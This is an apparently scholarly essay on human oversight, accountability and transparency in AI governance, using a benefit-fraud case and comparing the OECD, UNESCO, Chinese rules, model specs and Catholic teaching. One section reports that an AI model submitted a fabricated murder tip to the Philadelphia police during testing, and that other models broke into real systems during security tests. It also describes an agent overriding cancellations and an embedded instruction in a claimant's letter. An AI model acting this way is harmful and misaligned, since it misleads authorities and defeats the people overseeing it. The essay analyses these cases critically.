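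Elish's concept fits this case only in part. The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had some control, and watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task at which people predictably fail, and had removed the braking system and the colleague that might have compensated. Vasquez partly deserved the blame she received, but it seems wrong that so little criminal blame fell on anyone else.

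The caseworker in the benefit-fraud case is easier to turn into a crumple zone because he signs his decisions. Suppose a newspaper reports that a family lost its flat after an unjustified fraud check. The agency replies that a person made the decision, and it disciplines the caseworker who approved it. He had five minutes to review the file and a score without reasons, so he lacked some of the conditions for effective oversight. The managers who set his workload and bought the system are not named in the file. The expert group's rule that an accountable entity must be identifiable does not prevent this and could make it worse, since he is the easiest person to identify.

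Overseers should still answer for some things, because a caseworker who expects no questions has less reason to read carefully. He should answer for what was in his power, such as approving a check after noticing that a payslip belonged to somebody else. For the rest, the forum has to ask who decided how many files he would get, what the screen would show him and what would happen if he disagreed with the score. A parliamentary committee can put those questions to the director, but a disciplinary hearing about one caseworker probably won't.

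### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder with no overseer nearby to take the blame. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). It added that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

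The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police described the delay as two months and called it "unacceptable". If the 7 October date is right, the police were told 81 days after the tip was submitted, and Anthropic was unaware of the incident for the first 72 of those days.

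Judged by the expert group's requirement, Anthropic's conduct looks better than the police statement suggests. The company could reconstruct what the model had done, told the agencies concerned, and published an account on 9 October. The group had asked for the ability to report and respond but set no deadline, so a company could have waited a year and still claimed to comply. A duty to report within a few days of discovery would have saved only about a week. Shortening the other 72 days would require companies to review their models' actions on live websites soon after they happen.

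The incident also shows that the guidelines assume an affected person can find out whom to hold to account. The police had an anonymous tip among their spam and no reason to connect it with an AI company. The accountable company could be identified only because it came forward.

Bovens's other two elements were present in a weak form. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic representatives after learning of the tip, which gave them an opportunity to ask questions. The officials passed judgement and demanded stronger safeguards, but they could not order any. Anthropic itself chose to change its training and, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, to cut off live web access for internal evaluations. It also briefed the White House, which, according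 to Prokerala, directed AI companies to secure their systems. The public was less able to judge because Anthropic withheld the names of organisations involved in other incidents after some of them asked it to.

Anthropic had gone further over earlier incidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It signed an agreement that let METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently. METR received access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who were free to share confidential information. This comes close to what the expert group meant by an independent audit. But the agreement was for eight weeks, and both sides had to consent to any extension. An investigator invited by a company can ask searching questions, but the company can also decide not to invite it again.

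As for the responsibility gap, nobody at Anthropic told the model to lie to the police, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would land on a page about a murder. But the company did decide to let a model perform tasks it invented on random live websites, some of which were bound to have forms that send what is entered to a real person.

### What liability law adds

Under liability law, actors must answer to a court, which can order them to pay damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it disputed whether software was a product.

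Product liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to continue learning when they assess whether it is defective, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. This answers Matthias's argument as far as compensation is concerned, except that manufacturers can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

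The directive also helps people who cannot see how a system works. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability to the injured person by blaming a third party, such as a human operator, who contributed to the damage.

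The directive is much more useful to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car than to the claimant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination on their own. The claimant therefore has no product liability claim if the fraud check only leaves her with a late-rent charge, or on the ground alone that the system selected her because of her origin. The directive is also aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, while her main complaint is against the agency.

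In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to deal with claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order companies and public bodies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

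The claimant has lost less than it seems, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a human then makes the harmful decision, on the grounds that the damage can be traced to that person's conduct in the ordinary way. The agency would have argued that its caseworker made the decision. She can still seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation if the agency broke data protection rules and this caused her harm, including distress. Otherwise she depends on her country's law on the liability of public bodies, and will usually have to prove what went wrong between the system's score and the caseworker's signature.

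## How other guidelines define the same three ideas

While the expert group was writing its guidelines, many other bodies were writing their own. In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, felt as if she heard about a new set of AI principles every other day. She told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that she noticed "some recurring vocabulary" but wondered how similar it really was.

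### What the surveys counted

Two surveys from those years addressed that question. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), analysed 84 documents and sorted their contents under 11 principles. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document qualified if it came from an institution, referred to AI in its title or description, expressed a moral preference for some course of action, and was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), identified 47 principles in 36 prominent documents and grouped them into eight themes.

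| | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 36 |
| Transparency | 87 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Accountability | 71 per cent, under "responsibility" | 97 per cent |
| Human autonomy or control | 40 per cent, under "freedom and autonomy" | 69 per cent, under "human control of technology" |

In both surveys, human autonomy or control was the least common of the three ideas. The gap between 40 and 69 per cent is harder to interpret, because the two teams counted different things. Jobin and colleagues looked for words such as consent, choice and self-determination. Fjeld and colleagues looked for human control, including human review of automated decisions and the chance to opt out of them. A guideline that requires a supervisor for every machine but never mentions freedom would count in the second survey but might not count in the first. The second survey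 also covered prominent documents, which may be more thorough than average.

Guidelines also vary with the type of organisation that wrote them. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, all published between 2016 and mid-2019. They found that public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more ethical topics than companies did and engaged more with law.

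These figures describe an earlier period, because all three teams collected their documents before UNESCO and China published the texts discussed below and before hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots.

### Why the same word can hide different duties

Jobin and colleagues grouped accountability, liability and "acting with integrity" under responsibility. They therefore counted a company's request that its engineers be honest in the same category as a government's call for victims to be compensated. The guidelines they reviewed rarely defined responsibility or accountability. They differed on who was responsible, such as developers or a whole industry, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The meaning of autonomy varied as much. Some documents used the word for freedom from surveillance or manipulation, and others for the freedom to flourish or to withdraw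 consent.

Where a guideline places an idea in its list can also change the idea's meaning. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) puts transparency under accountability, redress under justice, and human agency and oversight under "Governance", with the gloss "control the AI". Under that scheme, the agency in the benefit-fraud case could publish a description of its scoring system and report this as progress on accountability. The expert group would count the publication only as transparency, and would still ask how a claimant gets a wrong decision corrected.

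Counting the guidelines that agree can also overstate how independent their agreement is. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from a text by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so a survey that includes both documents counts one opinion twice. Vague terms are easy to endorse because they can leave disagreements hidden. Two governments can both support "human autonomy" without finding out that they disagree about whether a claimant may refuse automated scoring.

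A better comparison asks what each text would require of the benefits agency.

### The OECD and human agency as a safeguard

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, a few weeks after the expert group published its guidelines. The principles were the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves, and 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, now endorse them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. They are not legally binding. Most of the duties fall on "AI actors", those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, which includes the developer and the agency but not the claimant.

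In its 2019 text, the OECD asked AI actors for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". It did not define that phrase, which could mean that a person decides each case or that people decide what machines are for. In May 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The new wording matches the expert group's heading.

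The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives human agency a narrower meaning. It treats the capacity for agency and oversight as an example of a safeguard, meant partly to deal with misuse and "uses outside of intended purpose". Suppose the benefits agency bought its system to select claims for fraud checks, and a manager starts using the scores to decide whose housing benefit to cut. The OECD clause fits this case well, since someone should be able to notice the misuse and stop it. It does much less for a claimant whom the system scores as its designers intended. The OECD also lists the autonomy of individuals among the values that AI actors should respect, but it doesn't connect it to anything a claimant could do.

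Another change in 2024 strengthened oversight by adding that people should be able to override a system, repair it or take it out of service if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. An agency could have a human on the loop, as the expert group defined it, and still fall short of this, because that definition does not require a way to stop the system.

On transparency, the OECD wants people harmed by an AI system's output to have the information they need to challenge it. It requires plain information about the factors behind an output only where this is "feasible and useful", which leaves the agency about as much discretion as the expert group's "to the extent possible". The OECD defines accountability as AI actors answering, according to their roles, for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. This definition includes what Bovens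 calls an actor but not what he calls a forum.

Guidelines draw the boundaries between these categories differently. The expert group treated traceability as part of transparency, while the OECD placed it under robustness and safety in 2019, then moved it to accountability in 2024. An agency must keep much the same records under all three headings, but the intended reader could be an auditor, a safety engineer or an official accountable for a mistake.

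### UNESCO and the decisions people should keep

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021 with the support of all 193 member states, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. UNESCO addresses governments first and AI actors second, so it can ask for things no single company could provide.

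UNESCO's definition of human oversight covers supervision by individuals and, where appropriate, "inclusive public oversight". Under this definition, a caseworker who reads a file exercises oversight, and so does a parliamentary committee or a panel of citizens that examines whether the agency should score claimants at all. This comes closer than the OECD text to describing the role of citizens in human agency. It also gives "oversight" a democratic meaning that the expert group only touched on when it mentioned public enforcers.

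UNESCO accepts that people will often rely on AI because it works well, but humans must still decide whether to hand over control, and a machine can never take over ultimate responsibility. This resembles the "decide-to-delegate" model of Floridi and colleagues, but UNESCO sets a firmer limit by saying that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It also says that a human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse.

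The words "as a rule" are necessary because an emergency brake shouldn't have to wait for a person's approval. However, a government could also use them to describe almost any weapons system as an exception. The clause on decisions that are hard to reverse is more useful to the claimant. If a fraud check delays her payment and she loses her flat, she could argue that the clause applies, because paying her later will not bring the flat back. A caseworker already makes the final determination in her case, but UNESCO does not say how much thought he must give it.

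The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises UNESCO's recommendation as asking states to make sure that liability can always be attributed "to humans". The recommendation itself also allows liability to be attributed to existing legal entities, such as companies and public bodies. The caseworker is less likely to become a moral crumple zone if a court or an ombudsman can hold the agency itself responsible. But the agency's managers can also use its responsibility to avoid their own, so it helps that UNESCO ties responsibility to each actor's role.

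UNESCO also advises states not to give AI systems legal personality. Otherwise the agency might answer a compensation claim by saying that the scoring system made the mistake, and the claimant would have to seek payment from a system that owns nothing.

UNESCO's passages on transparency are unusually concrete. People should know when AI has informed a decision about them and have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights. Where the expert group asked for "accessible mechanisms" of redress, UNESCO says people should be able to make their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. If the agency adopted only this clause, the claimant would gain more than from most of the assessment list.

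Member states have to report to UNESCO on what they have done with its recommendations, but UNESCO can't penalise a government that has done nothing.

### China's norms and the right to withdraw

On 25 September 2021, a Chinese committee on AI governance issued a code of ethics with six fundamental norms, which cover the whole life cycle of AI, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021). Under the norm on control, as translated in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, people have full power to make their own decisions, may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may stop interacting with it or suspend its operation at any time. Suppliers should tell users that a product contains AI and offer them an easy way to leave its AI mode.

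The expert group included a similar right to opt out and withdraw in its December 2018 draft but later removed it. As written, the Chinese norms therefore protect this part of human agency better than the final European text does.

The committee gave the right to "humans" without distinguishing users, operators and affected people, so it is unclear who holds it. The norm works for a customer who wants to stop talking to a shop's chatbot. But if every claimant could suspend the fraud-scoring system at any time, it would hardly ever run, so the power to suspend it must belong to the agency or the authorities above it. The claimant is left with the right to leave a service, which doesn't help her because she never chose to use the system. The norms also forbid uses of AI that endanger national security or public safety, so a person's freedom to choose doesn't extend to uses that the state considers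 dangerous in these ways.

On accountability, the committee held that humans bear ultimate responsibility. It asked everyone involved, including officials who plan and regulate AI, to examine their own conduct, set up accountability mechanisms and not evade scrutiny. This is more than the expert group required of governments. The committee also asked developers to make their algorithms more transparent, easier to explain, more reliable and more controllable. Transparency here helps those who supervise the technology at least as much as it helps people who want to object.

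The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, notes in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the norms specify no enforcement methods or punishments. Later Chinese rules supply part of what was missing. Trial measures that took effect in December 2023 require ethics committees to review risky research in science and technology. Outside experts must conduct a second review of certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. China then drafted separate measures for AI, which would require reviews of activities that may pose ethical risks to health, human dignity, the environment or public order, as Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* explains.

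These reviews provide a forum for accountability, since a developer has to persuade a committee. But they move away from the individual rights of 2021. The claimant does not take part in the review, and a committee that approves a system before its first use will not learn that her rent was late.

### When the guideline is written for the model

The OECD, UNESCO and the Chinese committee all tell people and organisations what to do. More recently, AI companies have begun to publish documents that describe how a model itself should behave, and to train their models on them. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls these documents model specifications, reports that little independent guidance exists on how to write one, and identifies eight open problems.

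Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour, but admits that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The constitution generally ranks safety above ethics. Safety here chiefly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present stage of AI development. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape monitoring to prevent people from correcting it.

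Anthropic's idea of oversight differs from all the earlier ones. The expert group defined oversight as something people are able to do, and Anthropic describes a complementary disposition in the machine that makes that ability useful. If the benefits agency used an AI agent that restarted a fraud check whenever a caseworker cancelled it, his reject button would be useless. A model that accepts correction solves that problem, but the caseworker would still have only five minutes per file.

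The constitution deals with human agency mainly through helpfulness. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, a lonely subscriber might like a chatbot but reject its pleas for him to stay once he understood their purpose. Those pleas would be wrong by this standard even if he never complained.

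OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Human agency is now one of the Model Spec's five core values. It means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

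OpenAI recognises that a model's judgement can conflict with a user's agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the danger of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may mention that she could regret it tomorrow, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision she has already made. This account of agency is more careful than the expert group's phrase about helping people make better choices in accordance with their goals, because it covers cases where the software is probably right about those goals. Under the new Spec's section on oversight, models should also support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report evidence that oversight has failed.

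Mowshowitz finds the Spec closer to a set of rules for action and Anthropic's constitution closer to an account of character. Outsiders can check a transcript against rules more easily than against a description of character, but the description may give better guidance in cases nobody foresaw. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases.

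Both documents set an order of authority over the model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what remains. Anthropic's order is similar. If the benefits agency built its fraud system on such a model, the agency would be the developer and the caseworker the user. Suppose the claimant attached a letter with the sentence "Cancel this check." The model should treat her sentence as information about the case, not as an instruction. That is sensible, since otherwise anyone could cancel a check by asking. OpenAI's value of care covers the circumstances of people affected by a model's work, so the model should take the claimant's interests into account, but she has no authority over it.

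OpenAI has since discussed agency at the scale of humanity as a whole. *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for preserving both individual agency and "humanity's control over its own future", and supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the other. For example, humanity could keep firm control of AI through its governments while one of them ran a fraud-detection system that no claimant could question.

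Each company writes, interprets and revises its own text. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Publishing the text at least lets outsiders compare the models' behaviour with it.

### The human person in Catholic teaching

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to its full title. The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers. Choosing that date places AI in a tradition of teaching about labour and social justice. An encyclical carries authority for Catholics but has no legal force.

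Catholic teaching seeks to protect every person, whether or not she uses technology, so it does not need to define who counts as a user. It also understands agency differently from the expert group. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier Vatican note on AI, reserves moral agency for human beings, who act freely and accept the consequences. On this view, a caseworker who signs eighty checks without reading them has failed to exercise his agency, even if the software left him free to refuse. The expert group focused on how AI affects people's choices and paid less attention to what people owe others when they choose.

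Like UNESCO, *Antiqua et Nova* holds people ultimately responsible for decisions made with AI. It also calls for accountability at each stage of the process, so the managers who bought the scoring system would be accountable as well as the caseworker who signs.

Only the Chinese reviewers and the companies that wrote some of the texts in the table can enforce any of them directly.

| Document | Who is protected | Who must act | Who can enforce it |
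|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | People whom AI systems affect | AI actors; governments through their policies | No one; the OECD monitors progress |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | All people, and the environment | Governments first, then AI actors | No one; governments report to UNESCO |
| Chinese ethical norms (2021) | Users, the public and national security | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | No one named |
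| Chinese draft measures on AI ethics reviews | People's health and dignity, the environment and public order | Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks | Reviewers |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Users, other people and society | The model, and Anthropic as its trainer | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Users, and others whom the model's work affects | The model, and OpenAI as its trainer | OpenAI |
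| *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) | The human person | Catholics, and others willing to follow its teaching | No one; its authority is moral |

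## Interventionist and human-centric approaches compared

The interventionist approach protects people mainly by giving someone the power to intervene in an AI system's operation, for example by rejecting a score or holding back a batch of letters. The human-centric approach relies mainly on the system's purposes, its design and the institutions around it to protect them.

Many governments, companies and researchers call their position human-centric or human-centred, but hardly any call themselves interventionist. Authors who defend intervention usually write about human oversight, human control or keeping a human in the loop. In economics, "interventionist" refers to a state that steers markets, and in philosophy to a theory of causation. The two labels are therefore more useful for classifying arguments than for classifying the people who make them. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement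 for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) bases an entire account on intervention and, as the title shows, treats it as part of human-centred AI.

The 2019 guidelines contain both ideas, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. In its principle on autonomy, the expert group wrote that the division of tasks between people and machines should follow human-centric design principles, and added that "This means securing human oversight over work processes in AI systems." But oversight alone does not make a system human-centric, because an official can carefully supervise a system that has a bad purpose. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, combines the ideas in a similar way, describing AI as a tool that serves people and respects their dignity, and that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

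### The case for stepping in

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes the interventionist idea that overseers should detect malfunctions or violations of fundamental rights and intervene.

One argument for this is that someone has to correct errors where they occur. Suppose a claimant spends six weeks in hospital and her nephew pays her rent from his own account. The benefits agency's system treats the missing rent payments as a sign that she has moved out, and gives her a high fraud score. The system's designers did not anticipate this, and a better version might take months to build. A caseworker has an advantage here because he can ring the nephew and settle the matter in ten minutes. Herrmann cites the view that humans decide better than AI when a situation is ambiguous or information is missing, but that is too general, since people misjudge ambiguous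 cases too.

Another argument for intervention is that it makes clear who is responsible. If a particular caseworker has the power to call off a fraud check, the claimant knows whom to approach, and a court or parliamentary committee knows whom to question. But the caseworker may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Interventionists can reply that an organisation should record who holds each power. The file would then show who set the threshold and who decided how many cases each caseworker gets, as well as who approved the check.

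This argument does not depend on people being more accurate than machines. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, describes human involvement as "a normative and political choice" and says people might deliberately keep it even if software became able to do the overseeing.

It is also fairly easy to check whether someone has the power to intervene. An inspector can visit the agency, ask a caseworker to cancel a test case, and see whether the payment goes out. No comparable test shows that a system serves human dignity, which matters for voluntary guidelines because an organisation can call itself human-centric with almost no effort. But the inspector learns only that the cancel button works, not whether caseworkers notice the errors for which they need it, and the experimental evidence on that is less reassuring.

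### Intervenability as a design requirement

Software designers can make intervention easier or harder. Herrmann uses "intervenability" to describe systems that let people notice a problem, temporarily change what the system does, and then let it continue. He developed the idea from earlier work with Albrecht Schmidt on real-time processes such as automatic parking. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the car, which finishes parking once they have passed.

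An emergency stop instead shuts the process down, and people may hesitate to use it if restarting is slow or expensive. Switching a function off also has risks. Herrmann describes lorry drivers who turn off their emergency brake assistant near motorway entrances, where merging cars can trigger unwanted braking. Some forget to turn it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time and then signal that it was on again.

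Herrmann extends the idea to decisions about individual cases, including fraud detection. He distinguishes six levels of intervention by the mental effort they require, which depends mainly on how much a person has to plan ahead. The table applies them to the benefits agency.

| Level | What the person does | Example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects an outcome until a deadline passes or new information arrives | Puts the fraud check on hold until the claimant leaves hospital |
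| 2 | Rejects or changes the decision in the current case | Asks for one document instead of ordering a full check |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current case | Removes a job that belongs to someone else and has the system score the claim again |
| 4 | Changes settings to explore their effect on the current case | Alters one fact at a time to see what drives the score |
| 5 | Changes settings for a type of future case | Tells the system to ignore changes of address in a flooded district for two months |
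| 6 | Intervenes in several connected cases and considers side effects | Pauses checks on four people in one household whose benefits depend on each other |

At every level, the change to the system is temporary. Herrmann calls a lasting change reconfiguration, and he thinks an organisation should consider one whenever people keep making the same correction. In his example, which is close to the benefit-fraud case, a system wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of social fraud. The organisation should then change the system, since it makes little sense for staff to keep correcting cases one by one. To notice such a pattern, it has to record interventions, preferably with the reasons for them. Designers can then also use the interventions to learn what they got wrong.

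Herrmann argues that intervention should be exceptional and that people should not have to watch a system constantly. If a system needs routine correction, he thinks it should be reconfigured or replaced. He also holds that the organisation must be "in the loop" as well as the individual, because many employees will reject a system's result only if their managers support them. Managers have to decide who may intervene, how, and under what conditions.

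These rules matter most at the higher levels. Putting one check on hold is part of a caseworker's job, but changing how the system treats a whole district is a policy decision, so the agency might reserve level 5 for a senior official.

There is little evidence for the proposal. Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, without testing them on users. He knows of individual functions that allow intervention, such as the party button on a heating system, but of no complete interface to study. Laboratory experiments are difficult too, because intervention is meant for rare problems that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce. The proposal also has a gap, because the levels describe only what users of a system can do. The claimant is not a user, so she has to persuade a caseworker to act for her.

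### The case for starting with purpose and design

The expert group defined the human-centric approach in the glossary of its 2019 guidelines as one that strives to make human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the group wrote that AI should serve humanity and the common good, "with the goal of improving human welfare and freedom".

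Supporters of this approach can argue that other people have already made the most important choices by the time a caseworker sees a score. The agency could also use its records to find people who receive less money than the law entitles them to. If it chooses to search only for overpayments, a caseworker can still reject an unjustified check, but even a perfect one cannot help underpaid people whose files never reach him.

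How an organisation divides tasks between people and software also matters. The agency could have the software select suspects and the caseworker approve them, or have the software gather the relevant documents and leave the judgement to him. He signs the decision in both cases, but only the second arrangement requires him to think about the claim before he knows the software's conclusion.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends that designers aim for high levels of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and can delete the result. Shneiderman blames the common assumption that more automation must mean less human control on a list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published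 in 1978. Its ten levels run from human control to full computer autonomy, so more automation on this scale always means less human control.

The separate axes also help distinguish two kinds of failure, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation, with too little human control, and over-control, with too little automation. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) illustrates the danger of excessive autonomy with trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can use their authority to intervene. An example of over-control would be a benefits agency whose caseworkers had to approve every database query, so that claimants waited months for their money.

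Shneiderman shows that people can keep one valuable kind of control over automated systems, which is the ability to set goals, adjust how a system works and reverse its results. His argument fails if control means making each decision oneself, since software that scores 5,000 claims overnight has taken over a task that people used to do. An agency still has to decide whether the kind of control he describes is enough when people's income is at stake.

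The axis for human control also doesn't specify whose control is measured. The agency could give its caseworkers a well-designed screen with explanations and adjustable settings, and score highly on both axes, even if the claimant had no more influence than before.

In *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a 2021 discussion of Shneiderman's work in Issues in Science and Technology, three researchers endorsed his vision of "humans first" but proposed extending it to "human values first". They would begin with the role of users in design, then identify and involve other stakeholders before turning to the technology. If the benefits agency followed this order, it would talk to claimants and advice centres before asking any developer for a price. It might learn that most overpayments start with a confusing question on the form, in which case a new form would do more good than a fraud score.

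### Does EU policy expect too much of the overseer?

*Human Control over Automation*, by the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu (2020), is the most detailed criticism of how EU policy combines the two approaches. It examines the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy, the expert group's guidelines, and the Commission's communication on those guidelines. Koulu uses the political scientist Carol Bacchi's method of working backwards from a proposed solution to the problem it takes for granted. By this method, proposing human oversight as the solution assumes that the problem is a technology that threatens to escape human control.

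Koulu found that the wording of the documents is consistent with this. They describe AI systems as acting, learning and threatening people's autonomy, but rarely mention the developers who build them or the organisations that buy them. The documents also treat humans and machines as separate parties, one of which should be in charge of the other. Koulu traces this division to a 1951 study for which the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up 11 statements about what humans and machines each do better. He listed judgement and improvisation among the human strengths, and speed and computation among the machine strengths. Later researchers paid more attention to how people and machines work together, and when they do, it is often hard to say who did what.

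They also learned why people make poor supervisors, studying boredom, automation bias and how frequent alarms wear down attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation can take away the easy part of an operator's job and make the difficult part harder. Koulu argues that EU policy ignored these findings and presented oversight as a solution. She calls the focus on human control "insufficient and misguided".

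Koulu offers two explanations for the appeal of human oversight. The first is legitimacy. Law attributes decisions to humans, or to organisations that it treats as persons, so having a human in the process reassures people whether or not that person can do much. The second is convenience. Legislators can create a right to human oversight and developers can build a function for it, which is easier than a long public argument about power and inequality. Koulu warns that once the idea is part of the law, lawyers will find it harder to question the assumption behind it.

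Parts of this criticism are too harsh on the expert group. In its assessment list of April 2019, the group asked organisations what safeguards they had against overconfidence in AI at work, so it was aware of the problem. It also required more testing where oversight was weaker, which shows that it did not rely on oversight alone. Koulu mostly treats the overseer as the operator of a system, although she acknowledges that the documents do not, and so leaves out much of what the group meant by "on the loop" and "in command".

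An interventionist can accept all the research Koulu cites and conclude that organisations need better oversight, with fewer files, clearer screens and more support from managers. Her criticism still applies to the guidelines because the expert group never said what an agency should do if its caseworkers still cannot supervise the system after these changes.

Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that EU technology law tacitly assumes "human exceptionalism", the belief that a human in the process makes it trustworthy. People are flawed too, but in familiar ways. The belief may protect bad practices merely because humans carry them out, and it may lead legislators to overlook well-designed automation. Schwemer and Koivisto ask where in a process a human is necessary, why, and by what standard anyone could judge the result. They also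 distinguish overseeing a system, intervening when an automated decision fails, and reviewing a decision after a complaint. An agency that offers claimants only a review can truthfully say that a human is involved, even if that person first sees the file six weeks after payments stopped.

Sterz and colleagues report that doubts about human supervisors have led to calls for a more institutional form of oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such proposal, by the researcher Ben Green, as promising. Under Green's proposal, people could still step in, but before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify its use and show evidence, rather than assume, that any planned human oversight will work.

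### Is "human-centred" too narrow an idea?

The human-centric approach also has critics, some of whom share its aims. *Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, 2023) identifies three faults in how policy documents use the term.

One criticism of the human-centric approach is that governments borrowed it from human-centred design, a method for making products safe and easy to use, without adapting it, and so treat citizens as users. A designer trained in this method might make a benefits form much clearer without asking whether the agency should score the people who fill it in. Policy documents also tend to equate being human-centred with respecting fundamental rights. Sigfrids and colleagues consider rights essential, but only as a minimum that gives governments no guidance on how technology could improve people's lives. Finally, the term "human-centric" is so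 vague that officials cannot easily act on it, and organisations can use it to make the status quo look ethical.

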